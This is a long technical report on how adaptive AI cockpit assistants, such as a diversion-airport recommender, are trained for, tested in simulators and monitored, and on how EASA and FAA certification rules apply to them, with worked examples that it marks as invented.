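Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, studied 25 people, mostly students with some military training, as they used three simulated drones to protect a convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze. If they did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display added a message, a change of colour or a flashing box.

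In interviews afterwards, 88% said they had not noticed these cues. Yet some described acting on the messages, so they may have seen them without realising that they depended on where they had been looking.

Participants scored better with the cues overall, but the improvement appeared only among those who did the unaided run first. Practice could explain this pattern even if the cues help everyone. If practice and the cues each added ten points, people who started unaided would gain 20 points on their second run, while those who started with the cues would show no change, gaining ten from practice and losing ten without the cues. However, the experiment cannot rule out that the cues help only people who already know the task. The cues did not significantly change how quickly participants made their first decision after an interruption.

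Jei and colleagues see the lack of notice as an advantage, because conspicuous alerts often annoy people. That is reasonable for a cue that only adds information. But a pilot who does not know how the cues work could take the absence of a message as proof that nothing has happened, when the eye tracker may only have recorded a glance in the right direction. As Sarter and Woods found with Boeing 737 pilots, people can look straight at a display without noticing a change.

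An unnoticed change is most dangerous when it removes information, alters what a control does or moves a task from one team member to another. Designers could ask whether pilots would act differently if they knew about the change. Brightening a display in sunlight would rarely matter, but hiding two of three possible airports could change the crew's decision, so the assistant should tell the crew that it has hidden them.

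### What pilots need to learn

An assistant is easy to learn if pilots quickly form a correct and lasting understanding of it, including its limits. If the assistant is adaptive, they need to know every way its behaviour can change, what triggers each change and how to reverse it. They also need to know where its advice is weak and what its failures look like from the pilot's seat.

Adaptation can quickly increase how much a pilot has to learn. The software in *AdaptiveCoPilot* gives each of three mental functions one of three labels, which makes 27 combinations before accounting for the task. Many lead to similar cues, but a pilot could not practise them all. The diversion assistant has only two forms of list and one trigger, so a short simulator session could cover it.

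Limits are harder to learn than functions because failures are rare. Imagine an assistant that gives seriously wrong advice once in 500 uses, and a pilot who uses it 200 times a year:

Chance of seeing no such failure in a year = (499 ÷ 500)²⁰⁰ = 67%

Two-thirds of pilots would therefore finish their first year without seeing the assistant fail. They also could not rule out a much worse system, because 200 correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%. Some pilots would miss a failure, since wrong advice does not always have visible consequences.

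Simulators can present automation failures more often than they occur in real flight. Vogl and colleagues summarise an experiment with simulated Moon landings in which people detected automation failures more accurately when the failures happened more often, whatever the level of automation. They recommend exposing pilots to frequent failures in training. Instructors would also need to explain that the real rate is much lower, and to include cases where the assistant is right but the pilot is inclined to reject its advice. Otherwise the training could replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

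*Training Challenges in Human* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) proposes training scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. Instructors would assess whether pilots notice their own confusion, say so and manage their workload while they resolve it. Such training would suit adaptive assistants well, because a pilot may not be able to tell whether an unexpected response is a fault or an adaptation. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not measure whether the training works.

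AI can also do some of the teaching. In *Hand by Hand*, Xiang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a flight trainer in which a language model monitors a simulated flight and guides the trainee's forearm with electrical muscle stimulation. The model's guidance was correct for 95.6% of the flight records in normal conditions and slightly fewer, 92.8%, in abnormal ones, when trainees need the most help. Xiang and colleagues also cite research showing that overly directive feedback can make learners dependent and less able to correct themselves.

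### Skills that pilots stop using

Pilots have to keep the skills they would need if the assistant failed. Accident records suggest that keeping these skills is already a problem with conventional automation. According to *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, one analysis found manual handling errors in more than 60% of the accidents investigated, often around a transition from automated control. Such figures cannot show whether the errors came from lost skill or from the surprise of a sudden handover.

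Air France Flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings and the automation handed control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as an example of skills declining through automation. But the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is that the pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude. They could not have lost a skill they were never taught, so refresher practice in ordinary manual flying might not have been enough.

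Experiments can measure more directly how a handover affects performance. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer than those with less to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. This slower recovery does not necessarily show a loss of skill, because people who were doing less of the task may have been following it less closely.

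Surgical skills can fade within a year of training. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that novices tested after a year had kept about 76% of their improvement in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors. The estimate for errors is very uncertain, ranging from 25% to 92%. Novice surgeons are a poor guide to experienced pilots, but a pilot's skill in an emergency procedure practised once a year could fade in a similar way.

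Feigh and colleagues suggest that adaptive systems could slow the loss of skills, because the pilot still does each task except when automation is necessary. However, an assistant that takes over whenever the workload is high leaves the pilot to practise only the easy parts. Vogl and colleagues recommend that pilots return to manual control periodically. With such an assistant, some of that practice would have to be under a high workload, which is safer in a simulator.

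### When an update makes good habits wrong

An update that improves an assistant can still make its users worse off for a while. Suppose the old version subtracted the reserve from the fuel on arrival, and the new version displays the total. A pilot who reads the new figure in the old way will overestimate the fuel available for delays.

Changes in the pattern of errors are harder to spot. In the earlier example, a pilot who is right 80% of the time follows the assistant only in routine situations, which make up four-fifths of cases. The assistant was right in 99% of routine situations and 54% of unusual ones. An update makes it right in 97% of routine situations and 90% of unusual ones, which raises its overall accuracy from 90% to 95.6%.

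| Version and habit | Team error |
|---|---|
| Old version, follow it only in routine situations | 4.8% |
| New version, same habit | 6.4% |
| New version, follow it in all situations | 4.4% |

The assistant makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but the pilot and assistant together make a third more errors until the pilot learns the new pattern. The pilot now ignores good advice in unusual situations and accepts slightly worse advice in routine ones. The crew need to know where the new version has become better or worse, not just that it is more accurate, and they need to practise the cases in which they should act differently.

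These figures are invented, and no cockpit experiment appears to have tested how pilots respond to updates after training. The nearest support is a warning from Feigh and colleagues that changes in how a system interacts can disrupt users' mental models. A fleet could also have two versions in service at once, so a pilot might fly with the old one in the morning and the new one in the afternoon.

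### Ways to keep adaptation learnable

Designers can limit these problems in several ways, which work best on different parts of the loop.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Announce each change | Pilots know that the behaviour has changed and can reverse it | Messages compete for attention when the pilot is busy |
| Set fixed bounds | Pilots can practise every form of response | The help fits some situations less well |
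| Let pilots set preferences | The assistant suits the pilot's way of working | Pilots may choose badly, and two pilots may want different settings |
| Delegate named tasks | Everyone knows who is doing what | The pilot needs time to delegate |
| Freeze the model between approved updates | Learned habits stay valid for longer | Known faults may remain until the next update |

The research supports announcing changes and making them easy to reverse. *Teaming with Technology* reports healthier trust when systems responded to events or to the user's state, showed what was changing and let the user override it quickly. When systems switched in response to performance, opaque or badly timed changes could damage trust and hinder skill retention. A visible label beside the shortened list could replace a spoken announcement and would not interrupt the radio.

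Fixed bounds are a logical way to handle the 27 combinations, though these studies do not compare a tightly limited assistant with a freer one. Bounds can also rule out some changes entirely. For instance, an assistant might be allowed to adjust the amount of detail but never to hide a warning or change what a switch does.

The evidence for preferences is weaker than their popularity with pilots suggests. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but letting them choose the level was no better than a fixed setting. However, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites research in which tailoring automation to an individual operator showed more potential than using group averages. An assistant could therefore calibrate its workload estimate to each pilot while keeping the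 same responses for everyone. Van Weelden and colleagues also recommend a short calibration for each pilot.

Delegation works more like giving instructions to a junior colleague. The pilot might say "handle the radio until we land" or "compare these two airports", and the assistant would do only that. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an interface for drone pilots with four levels of control, from manual flying to named manoeuvres called "plays". The approach looked promising, but participants wanted to combine several levels within one task. Feigh and colleagues note that delegation takes time and attention, which the pilot may not have. Crews could make it quicker and easier by agreeing on some tasks before take-off, as they already do when they brief an engine failure.

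For an airliner with two pilots, delegation is probably the best default for actions, because both pilots can hear the instruction and know when the task ends. Automatic adaptation is easier to justify for the amount of detail on a display, where a mistake is less serious and easy to reverse. An incapacitated pilot cannot delegate, so an assistant would then need authority to act, under a narrow rule that crews have practised.

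Freezing the model prevents it from changing between flights, but a new airport database or a different workload sensor can still change the assistant's advice. Manufacturers should therefore test those changes in the situations pilots practised in training, and tell crews where the assistant now responds differently.

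## Testing an assistant before pilots rely on it

Testing can start before the assistant exists, with a description of how crews do the job now, and should continue for as long as airlines use the assistant. Early methods are cheap and catch mistakes while the design is still easy to change. Simulators and test flights come closer to real flying, but each hour costs more, so they cover fewer situations.

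| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Which jobs change, and what could go wrong as a result | How pilots will behave |
| Cognitive walkthrough | Steps where a pilot would lack a cue or misread one | How often this would happen, especially under stress |
| Hidden person playing the AI | What pilots want from an assistant and how they react to it | The mistakes that real software would make |
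| Part-task simulation | Whether one function helps with one job | How that function affects the rest of the flight |
| Full simulation with inserted failures | Whether crews notice wrong advice while they are flying | How often rare failures occur |
| Flight trials | The effects of real weather, radio traffic and sensors | How crews respond to failures too dangerous to create in the air |
| Monitoring in service | What crews do over millions of flying hours | Why they do it |

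### From a task list to a hidden operator

The SafeTeam Consortium's design method includes a task analysis. Designers break the crew's work into single operations, note who performs each one, and classify each as collecting information, analysing information, deciding or acting. Then they mark every operation the assistant would change and list the risks and possible remedies. The HAIKU requirements could serve as a checklist at this stage.

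The consortium's example is an assistant that predicts unstable approaches. A false alarm could cause an unnecessary go-around, which has its own risks, and a missed prediction could make a dangerous approach seem safe. Another risk in the analysis is that the pilot monitoring, who must still watch the aircraft's speed and track, may do so less carefully once a machine is predicting trouble. The consortium suggests addressing this with recurrent training and well-chosen alert limits. Its remedy for false predictions is still "to be decided", which gives the later stages something specific to test.

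In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators go through a task and ask at each step whether the pilot would know what to do, notice the right control, connect it with the goal and see that the action had worked. For example, they might find that when the diversion assistant shortens its list under high workload, the crew has no indication that two airports are hidden. Sketches of the display are enough, but evaluators at a desk are not under pressure and may know the design too well.

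Pilots can also try an assistant before anyone has built it. In a Wizard of Oz study, participants believe they are using an AI, but a hidden person controls it. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a researcher watched 14 people explore a data dashboard and listened to them think aloud. The researcher sent them advice by chat, sometimes by editing a language model's draft. The researchers used the sessions to set design goals, not to judge whether the advice was effective.

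In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an experimenter with an electronically altered voice played "Alice", an AI teammate in a simulated spacecraft. The same person played Alice for every team to keep her behaviour consistent. A captain in another room could similarly play the diversion assistant, but would notice things that real software would miss and would make different mistakes. A script with planned errors and realistic delays would reduce this problem.

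### From one task to a whole flight

Part-task simulation tests working software on a single job, such as the preflight checklist in *AdaptiveCoPilot*. That trial's comparison with randomly chosen cues is worth copying because it let the researchers tell whether an effect came from adapting the cues or from adding more of them. Engineers can also run software without pilots and repeat each case many times, as Yuan and colleagues did with emergency procedures.

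In a full simulation, two pilots fly a complete flight, with radio calls, checklists and other traffic, while an instructor inserts failures. Some of these should be failures of the assistant, which might recommend a closed runway, respond a minute late, or freeze with an old list on the screen. However, crews expect trouble in a simulator, so they may check more carefully than they would late on a quiet night flight.

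Flight trials expose the assistant to real turbulence, glare, radio noise and sensor faults. At first, the assistant can run with its advice hidden from the crew, so that engineers can compare that advice with the crew's decisions. Later, the crew can use it with a safety pilot on board. The most dangerous errors, such as sending an aircraft to a runway that is too short for it, have to be tested only in the simulator.

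### Ratings and behaviour

Pilots' opinions of an assistant can differ from how they use it, so a test programme needs to measure both for each property. The table gives one possible pair of measures for each.

| Property | Subjective measure | Behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | System Usability Scale | Tasks completed correctly, and time taken |
| Predictability | Rating of how predictable the assistant seems | Share of pilots' forecasts that prove correct |
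| Dependability | Pilots' estimate of how often it is right | The assistant's recorded error rate |
| Transparency | Rating of how clear its reasons are | Whether pilots can find a planted error in its reasoning |
| Adaptation | Rating of how well timed its help is | Pilots' errors just after its behaviour changes |
| Learnability | Confidence after training | Correct use in unfamiliar cases three months later |
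| Calibrated trust | Trust questionnaire | Acceptance of right and wrong advice |
| Situation awareness | Pilots' rating of their own awareness | Correct answers when the simulator freezes |
| Workload | NASA-TLX | Speed of response to a small extra task |

### NASA-TLX and its weaknesses

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most widely used workload questionnaire. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988, after three years of development. Pilots rate six items from 0 to 100 in steps of five: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also choose the more relevant item from each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times a pilot chooses an item becomes its weight.

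Here is how one pilot might rate a busy diversion:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 3 |
| Effort | 65 | 2 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 |

Weighted score = [(70 × 4) + (20 × 0) + (80 × 5) + (40 × 3) + (65 × 2) + (55 × 1)] ÷ 15 = 65.7

Raw score = (70 + 20 + 80 + 40 + 65 + 55) ÷ 6 = 55

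The raw and weighted versions of the NASA-TLX give scores more than ten points apart for the same flight, so researchers need to choose one before they see the data. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the raw version is now recommended, because later research found that the weights add little.

They also describe several weaknesses in the workload scale. The performance item runs in the opposite direction from what people might expect, which can cause mistakes. The scale is not linear, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than 60. In two studies, people who did nothing but wait still scored 12.0 and 14.8. Poor performance can make a task feel harder in retrospect, so a high rating may be a result of the pilot's errors rather than their cause.

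A single workload rating after the flight cannot distinguish two frantic minutes from an hour of steady work. For an assistant that acts during brief peaks in workload, researchers could ask pilots for a quick rating every few minutes. A low rating can be a bad sign, because a pilot who has stopped checking the assistant's advice has less to do.

### Freezing the simulator

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests what pilots know about the flight. The instructor freezes the simulator without warning, hides the displays and asks questions with checkable answers. During a diversion, the crew might have to say which airport has the strongest crosswind, whether they can reach it with their fuel reserve intact, and how much fuel will remain after a ten-minute delay. These questions cover noticing, understanding and projecting, the three levels of situation awareness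 in Endsley's theory.

One flight simulator experiment, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, froze the simulation six times, for up to five minutes each. During the freezes, participants turned away from the displays and wrote answers to a total of 38 questions.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon et al., 2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews and concluded that the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is currently the best-supported method. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Common mistakes include freezing the simulator only once or twice, or asking all the questions at the end.

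Researchers disagree about whether the freezes disturb the task. Some reviews found that they can affect performance, while another found no effect in any of 11 studies that tested for one. Writing the questions also requires a detailed task analysis. Asking pilots to rate their own awareness is easier, but their ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

Better awareness does not guarantee better decisions. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues combined results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, corresponding to about 7% of the variation. Their analysis covered ten measures of awareness, and Moens and colleagues report stronger evidence for SAGAT in particular. Even so, a trial should score the crew's choice of airport as well as their answers to questions about the situation.

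### Trust questionnaires

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 items, seven expressing trust (for example, that the system is dependable) and five expressing distrust. Many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all 12 into one score.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire with 1,485 people, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. Two invented pilots, rating on a seven-point scale, show what a single score can hide:

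| Pilot | Average trust | Average distrust | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Pilot A finds the assistant useful but is wary of it, whereas pilot B has no strong feelings about it. The two pilots might behave very differently when its advice looks odd.

According to the expert review *Trust in Automation* (HRI Scale Database, 2025), the questionnaire's developers tested single words and then turned them into statements, but did not report how they did this or whether they tested the statements. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) adds that the questionnaire is less sensitive than some alternatives and tends to produce favourable answers.

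The nine-item Trust in Automated Systems Test has separate questions about understanding the system and about its performance. Moritz Körber's 19-item Trust in Automation scale adds subjects such as familiarity and the developers' intentions. A long questionnaire interrupts a flight, so some researchers instead ask repeatedly whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often used questionnaires they had made up themselves, which makes results hard to compare.

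A questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what pilots do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites several studies in which people's stated trust in a system differed considerably from their use of it. One reason may be that reliance also depends on self-confidence. A pilot who trusts the assistant may still ignore its suggested airport if he or she feels more certain of another.

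### A worked trial of the diversion assistant

The following trial is an invented example with 48 two-pilot airline crews. Half have the assistant, and the other half, the comparison group, have the charts, weather reports and performance tools that the airline uses today. Crews with the assistant first complete the same training that pilots would receive in service, which covers the assistant's known limits.

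Every crew flies eight scenarios, in random order:

| Scenario | Workload | Assistant's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fog closes the destination | Low | Correct |
| A passenger has a heart attack | Low | Correct |
| A blocked runway closes the destination | Low | Wrong: it has missed a notice that the recommended runway is closed |
| Wind at the destination exceeds limits | Low | Correct, but not the airport most crews would expect |
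| An engine fails | High | Correct |
| The hydraulics fail | High | Wrong: it assumes that the brakes work normally |
| Storms close in while fuel is low | High | Correct |
| The cabin loses pressure | High | Correct, but not the airport most crews would expect |

Crews can discover both errors from other information in the cockpit, so the trial tests their judgement rather than their luck. Before the first flight, a panel of captains who don't know the assistant's advice decides which airports are acceptable in each scenario.

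A quarter of the advice in the test is wrong, far more than in a usable product. At a realistic rate of 1 in 500, the 24 crews would probably receive no wrong advice. However, crews who have just caught one error will be more suspicious of the next recommendation, so the researchers should also report separately how crews respond to the first wrong advice they receive.

Freezing the simulator could give crews extra time to think, so each crew answers the SAGAT questions on two additional busy flights. Crews with the assistant also forecast its behaviour once on each of these flights. The researchers write down the pass criteria before the trial, and the assistant must meet all of them. The results below are invented too.

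| Measure | Pass criterion | Assistant | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable airport chosen, correct-advice scenarios | At most half the comparison group's rate | 7 of 144 (5%) | 22 of 144 (15%) | Pass |
| Unacceptable airport chosen, wrong-advice scenarios | At most 5 points above the comparison group | 17 of 48 (35%) | 7 of 48 (15%) | Fail |
| Correct forecasts under high workload | At least 80% | 41 of 48 (85%) | – | Pass |
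| Correct SAGAT answers | At most 5 points below the comparison group | 78% | 80% | Pass |
| Raw NASA-TLX | No higher than the comparison group | 52 | 58 | Pass |
| Trust | Average trust rating higher than average distrust | 5.4 and 2.3 | – | Pass |
| System Usability Scale | At least 68 | 81 | – | Pass |

The assistant passes six of the seven tests, but when its advice is wrong, crews do much worse than they would have without it. A manufacturer could still argue for it because crews with the assistant made 24 unacceptable choices overall, compared with 29 in the comparison group. If these results held in service, the assistant would reduce unacceptable choices as long as less than about a third of its advice was wrong.

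Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the bad choices are. Landing far from a repair base is expensive, while landing on a runway that is too short could kill people. The designers of this trial decided beforehand that crews must be able to recover from wrong advice, so the assistant goes back for redesign. If they had waited for the results, they would have been tempted to use the overall average as the main measure.

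Even this fairly large trial produces imprecise estimates. The gap in the wrong-advice scenarios is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 38. If both groups had made bad choices 15% of the time, the interval would still have extended about 14 points either side of zero, so a pass would have ruled out a very harmful effect but not a moderate one.

### What 300 clean trials prove

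Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by 300 clean trials supports a failure rate of no more than about 1%. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 clean trials. At 20 minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or nearly 14 years in a simulator that runs for 20 hours a day. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

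Auto-GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. By the same rule, this supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 560 pull-ups.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Flying the same fog scenario 300 times does not count as 300 trials of diversions in general. If an update changes the assistant's behaviour, the old trials no longer fully apply.

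### What four to eight pilots can find

Many of the simulator studies described so far involved four to eight pilots. A group of this size is likely to reveal a common design fault, as the four pilots at Cranfield did when the automatic checklist stopped halfway. The table gives the chance that at least one pilot in a group runs into a problem.

| Share of pilots the problem affects | Four pilots | Eight pilots |
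|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% |

A single pilot can reveal a fault, but it takes many to show that the fault is rare. If eight pilots use an assistant without difficulty, up to 31% of all pilots could still have a problem with it, by the same 95% standard, and with four pilots the figure rises to 53%. The 3 ÷ *n* shortcut is too rough for groups this small. Volunteers may also be more skilled or more interested in technology than the average pilot.

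Small studies are therefore most useful when they are run early and repeated. A team could test with five pilots, fix the problems found, test again with five others, and run the large trial once the design has stopped changing.

### Analysis, simulation and limits on authority

Learned models make the problem of rare failures worse. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers cannot predict from a few test points how such a system will perform elsewhere, partly because a small change in input can produce a very different output. It recommends denser testing, especially in unusual conditions and where training data are scarce. Test data that closely resemble the training data can also make a model look better than it is.

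Analysis can cover some cases that no trial will reach. Mathematical proof works best for small, rule-based parts, such as the program that switched navigation sensors only with the pilot's agreement. For a learned model, engineers can check relationships that should always hold. For example, if they increase only the crosswind at an airport, that airport's ranking should never improve. They can run this check on thousands of cases without knowing the best airport in any of them.

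Large-scale simulation can then run the assistant through diversions without a crew, which is the only practical way to reach 300,000 trials before the product enters service. But the results apply only to the kinds of weather, faults and traffic in the simulation, and they do not show what pilots would do with the advice. The Department of Defense considers simulation not yet ready for realistic mission tests of AI, and expects that simulations it has already validated for conventional systems will need validating again.

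Limits on authority reduce how much engineers have to prove about the learned model. Suppose a simple, separate program blocks any airport whose runway is too short. If the assistant recommends such an airport at most once in 1,000 uses, and the blocker misses at most 1 in 100 of these errors, then:

Rate at which the crew sees the error = 1 ÷ 1,000 × 1 ÷ 100 = 1 in 100,000

Engineers could support these two limits with about 3,000 trials of the assistant and 300 of the blocker, all without a failure, instead of 300,000 of the whole system. The blocker's trials must use the kinds of error the assistant actually makes. The two programs must also fail independently, which they would not do if both read the same outdated runway database. The blocker does not stop errors it was not designed to catch, such as a recommendation that ignores traffic.

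### Monitoring after approval

Some problems appear only in service, when thousands of crews use the assistant in conditions its developers did not foresee. The Department of Defense recommends introducing AI systems in phases, for example with limited functions or selected users. It also advises setting performance thresholds that trigger action, because performance can drift as conditions change or the system is updated.

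Monitoring a cockpit system in service can provide more evidence of how pilots really behave than any simulator trial could. For example, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which is conventional automation, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots train to respond promptly, but when Drozdowski and Michalski examined European radar data from nine million flight hours in *What's Going On Up There?*, they classified only 38% of these instructions as "followed".

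The measured compliance rate depends on how analysts define a correct response. Drozdowski and Michalski found much better compliance 12 seconds after the instruction, although pilots still flew almost a third of the instructions incorrectly. In Airbus's breakdown of the same study, pilots fell short of the required change in 29.8% of cases and responded wrongly or not at all in 11.5%, leaving about 59% correct. The difference probably comes from the scoring, since the full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), uses two methods. An airline that monitors an AI assistant should therefore define "accepted" and "rejected" before collecting data.

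Radar also cannot show why pilots responded as they did, or whether they had seen the other aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that it was "not well placed" to determine directly whether the incorrect responses had made flying less safe. Airlines can learn more from their own recorded flight data and from interviewing the crews. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* gives them guidance on using the data to check pilots' responses.

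An airline could record each recommendation from the diversion assistant, the information behind it, the crew's choice and the outcome. If crews normally reject 5% of the advice, a rise to 10% could trigger an investigation. A fall to 1% should trigger one too, because it could mean that the advice has improved or that crews have stopped checking it. To find out which, the airline could include wrong advice in the next simulator training and count how many crews accept it.

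## What aviation regulators require

The manufacturer has to show a regulator that an AI assistant built into an aircraft is safe to use before an airline can fly with it. As of December 2026, the binding requirements are still mostly those for ordinary cockpit equipment. Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted aviation rules specifically for AI, although EASA has published extensive drafts.

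### The existing rule on cockpit equipment

CS 25.1302 is the part of EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes that covers flight crew equipment. EASA adopted it in 2007, and the FAA added a very similar US rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. The US version is a regulation, while the European one becomes binding when EASA includes it in an aircraft's certification basis, the list of requirements that the manufacturer must meet.

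The rule covers installed equipment that pilots use from their seats, and it assumes they are qualified and trained to use it. The table shows how the rule's four parts apply to the assistant that shortens its list of diversion airports when the crew is busy.

| Requirement in CS 25.1302 | What it could mean for the diversion assistant |
|---|---|
| (a) Pilots have the controls and information they need for the task | The crew can see the runway, weather and fuel for each airport |
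| (b) Controls and information are clear, usable in the time available, and show the effects of the crew's actions | The fuel figure states whether it includes the reserve |
| (c) Behaviour that matters in operation is predictable and unambiguous, and lets the crew intervene | Pilots know when the list will shorten and can bring back the full one |
| (d) As far as practicable, the crew can manage the errors that are likely in service | A crew that selects the wrong airport can notice and undo it before the aircraft turns |

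According to EASA's guidance on the rule, to operate the equipment safely, pilots need enough information about how it will respond to their actions or to a change in the situation. They do not need to know its internal logic. A neural network could therefore meet the rule even if nobody can interpret its parameters, provided that pilots can predict its behaviour.

The guidance accepts designs that help the crew detect errors or recover from them, make the effects of errors obvious, discourage errors with a guard or confirmation step, or prevent errors from having any effect. The Cranfield researchers proposed that critical switches need one movement from the system and another from the pilot, which would be a confirmation step.

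An assistant on a portable tablet falls outside CS 25.1302 because it is not installed equipment. European rules for airline operations cover such apps instead and allow only functions whose malfunction or misuse would have at most a minor effect on safety. A company could bring a simple advisory app into the cockpit this way, but not one that can move an engine switch.

### Where learned systems strain the rule

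Evaluators can compare the behaviour of conventional equipment with a written description of what it should do, but a learned model has no complete description of this kind. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that a learned model's behaviour is still "neither random nor unpredictable", because it responds consistently to similar inputs. That is true for an engineer who can see all the inputs. CS 25.1302 concerns the pilot, who may not see the workload estimate that shortened the list, so a model that behaves repeatably in the laboratory can still fail the rule.

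Ordinary software tests do little to fill the gap. Engineers usually measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests run, to find untested parts. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage but reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves on other inputs.

EASA's imaginary co-pilot, Proxima, shows how hard the requirement could become to meet. AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation Updated Concept Paper* (2024) describes Proxima as able to extend the landing gear automatically. If Proxima followed written rules, the manufacturer could tell pilots the exact altitude and speed at which it would do this. If a learned model made the decision, the manufacturer would have to find out through testing when the gear extends, then show that pilots can anticipate it.

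Part (d), which deals with pilots' errors, raises a different problem. If an assistant that is working as designed recommends a poor airport and the crew accepts, the crew has arguably made an error, but so has the assistant. Another rule, CS 25.1309, requires dangerous system failures to be rarer the worse their effects are, but engineers traditionally apply it to things that break or malfunction. Neither rule quite fits bad advice from a working assistant, and a manufacturer could underestimate the risk by treating it as the crew's problem.

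### What EASA's drafts add

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, is guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, where the system assists pilots or shares tasks with them. It is not binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives. But EASA can refer to it in the document that records how an applicant on an individual project will handle an issue the existing rules do not cover.

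In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first step in turning this guidance into rules. The notice also covers Levels 1 and 2 and sets out general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) quotes EASA's aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable".

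The two documents cover some of the properties of a good assistant, though not always under the same names. The right-hand column follows EASA's description of the proposal in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

| Property | Objectives in Concept Paper Issue 2 | Related requirements in NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Define who does which task, and support a shared understanding of the situation | Design the system so that users understand its limits and can intervene safely |
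| Dependability | Test performance on independent data, and establish how far it holds in new cases | Set measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service |
| Transparency | Give clear explanations at the right time, with more detail on request | Make the system's operation explainable to its users |
| Adaptability | Let the system change the division of tasks, or accept a change from the user | Allow no learning in service, and control every update |
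| Learnability | Identify new skills that users need and old ones they may lose | Develop the necessary expertise in companies and authorities |

Predictability is the requirement that Issue 2's objectives match least closely. A clear division of tasks and a shared view of the situation help pilots anticipate the assistant. But Issue 2 expresses most of its human factors objectives as abilities the system should have, without a pass mark for the people using it. A manufacturer could meet these objectives and still not know whether pilots can predict the assistant's next action four times out of five.

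The requirements for dependability are the most detailed. The applicant must define the operational domain and show that the training and test data represent it. EASA also distinguishes the domain of the whole system from that of the learned component inside it. The system's domain might be airline flights in Europe in all seasons, while the component's domain sets limits on its inputs, such as crosswinds of up to 40 knots. If the crosswind reaches 45 knots, the aircraft is still within the system's domain, but nobody has shown that the component's output is valid. The assistant should detect this and tell the crew.

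Under Issue 2's transparency test, an explanation should help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. An explanation that only makes pilots more willing to accept advice would fail.

The adaptability objectives in Issue 2 describe a system that can change a display, suggest a better plan, handle the pilot's rejection of it, and alert a pilot who is making a poor decision when time is short. Such an alert could have helped the TransAsia crew when the pilot flying pulled back the wrong power lever. It is difficult to build because the system has to be right about the pilot's mistake, and a false alarm at such a moment could lead the pilot to make one.

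Regulators address learnability mainly through training. The Concept Paper covers the risk that pilots will lose skills, but an initial course would not show whether they still understand the assistant's limits three months later. Detailed training rules may follow, since EASA's plan for this rulemaking includes possible changes to the pilot licensing regulation.

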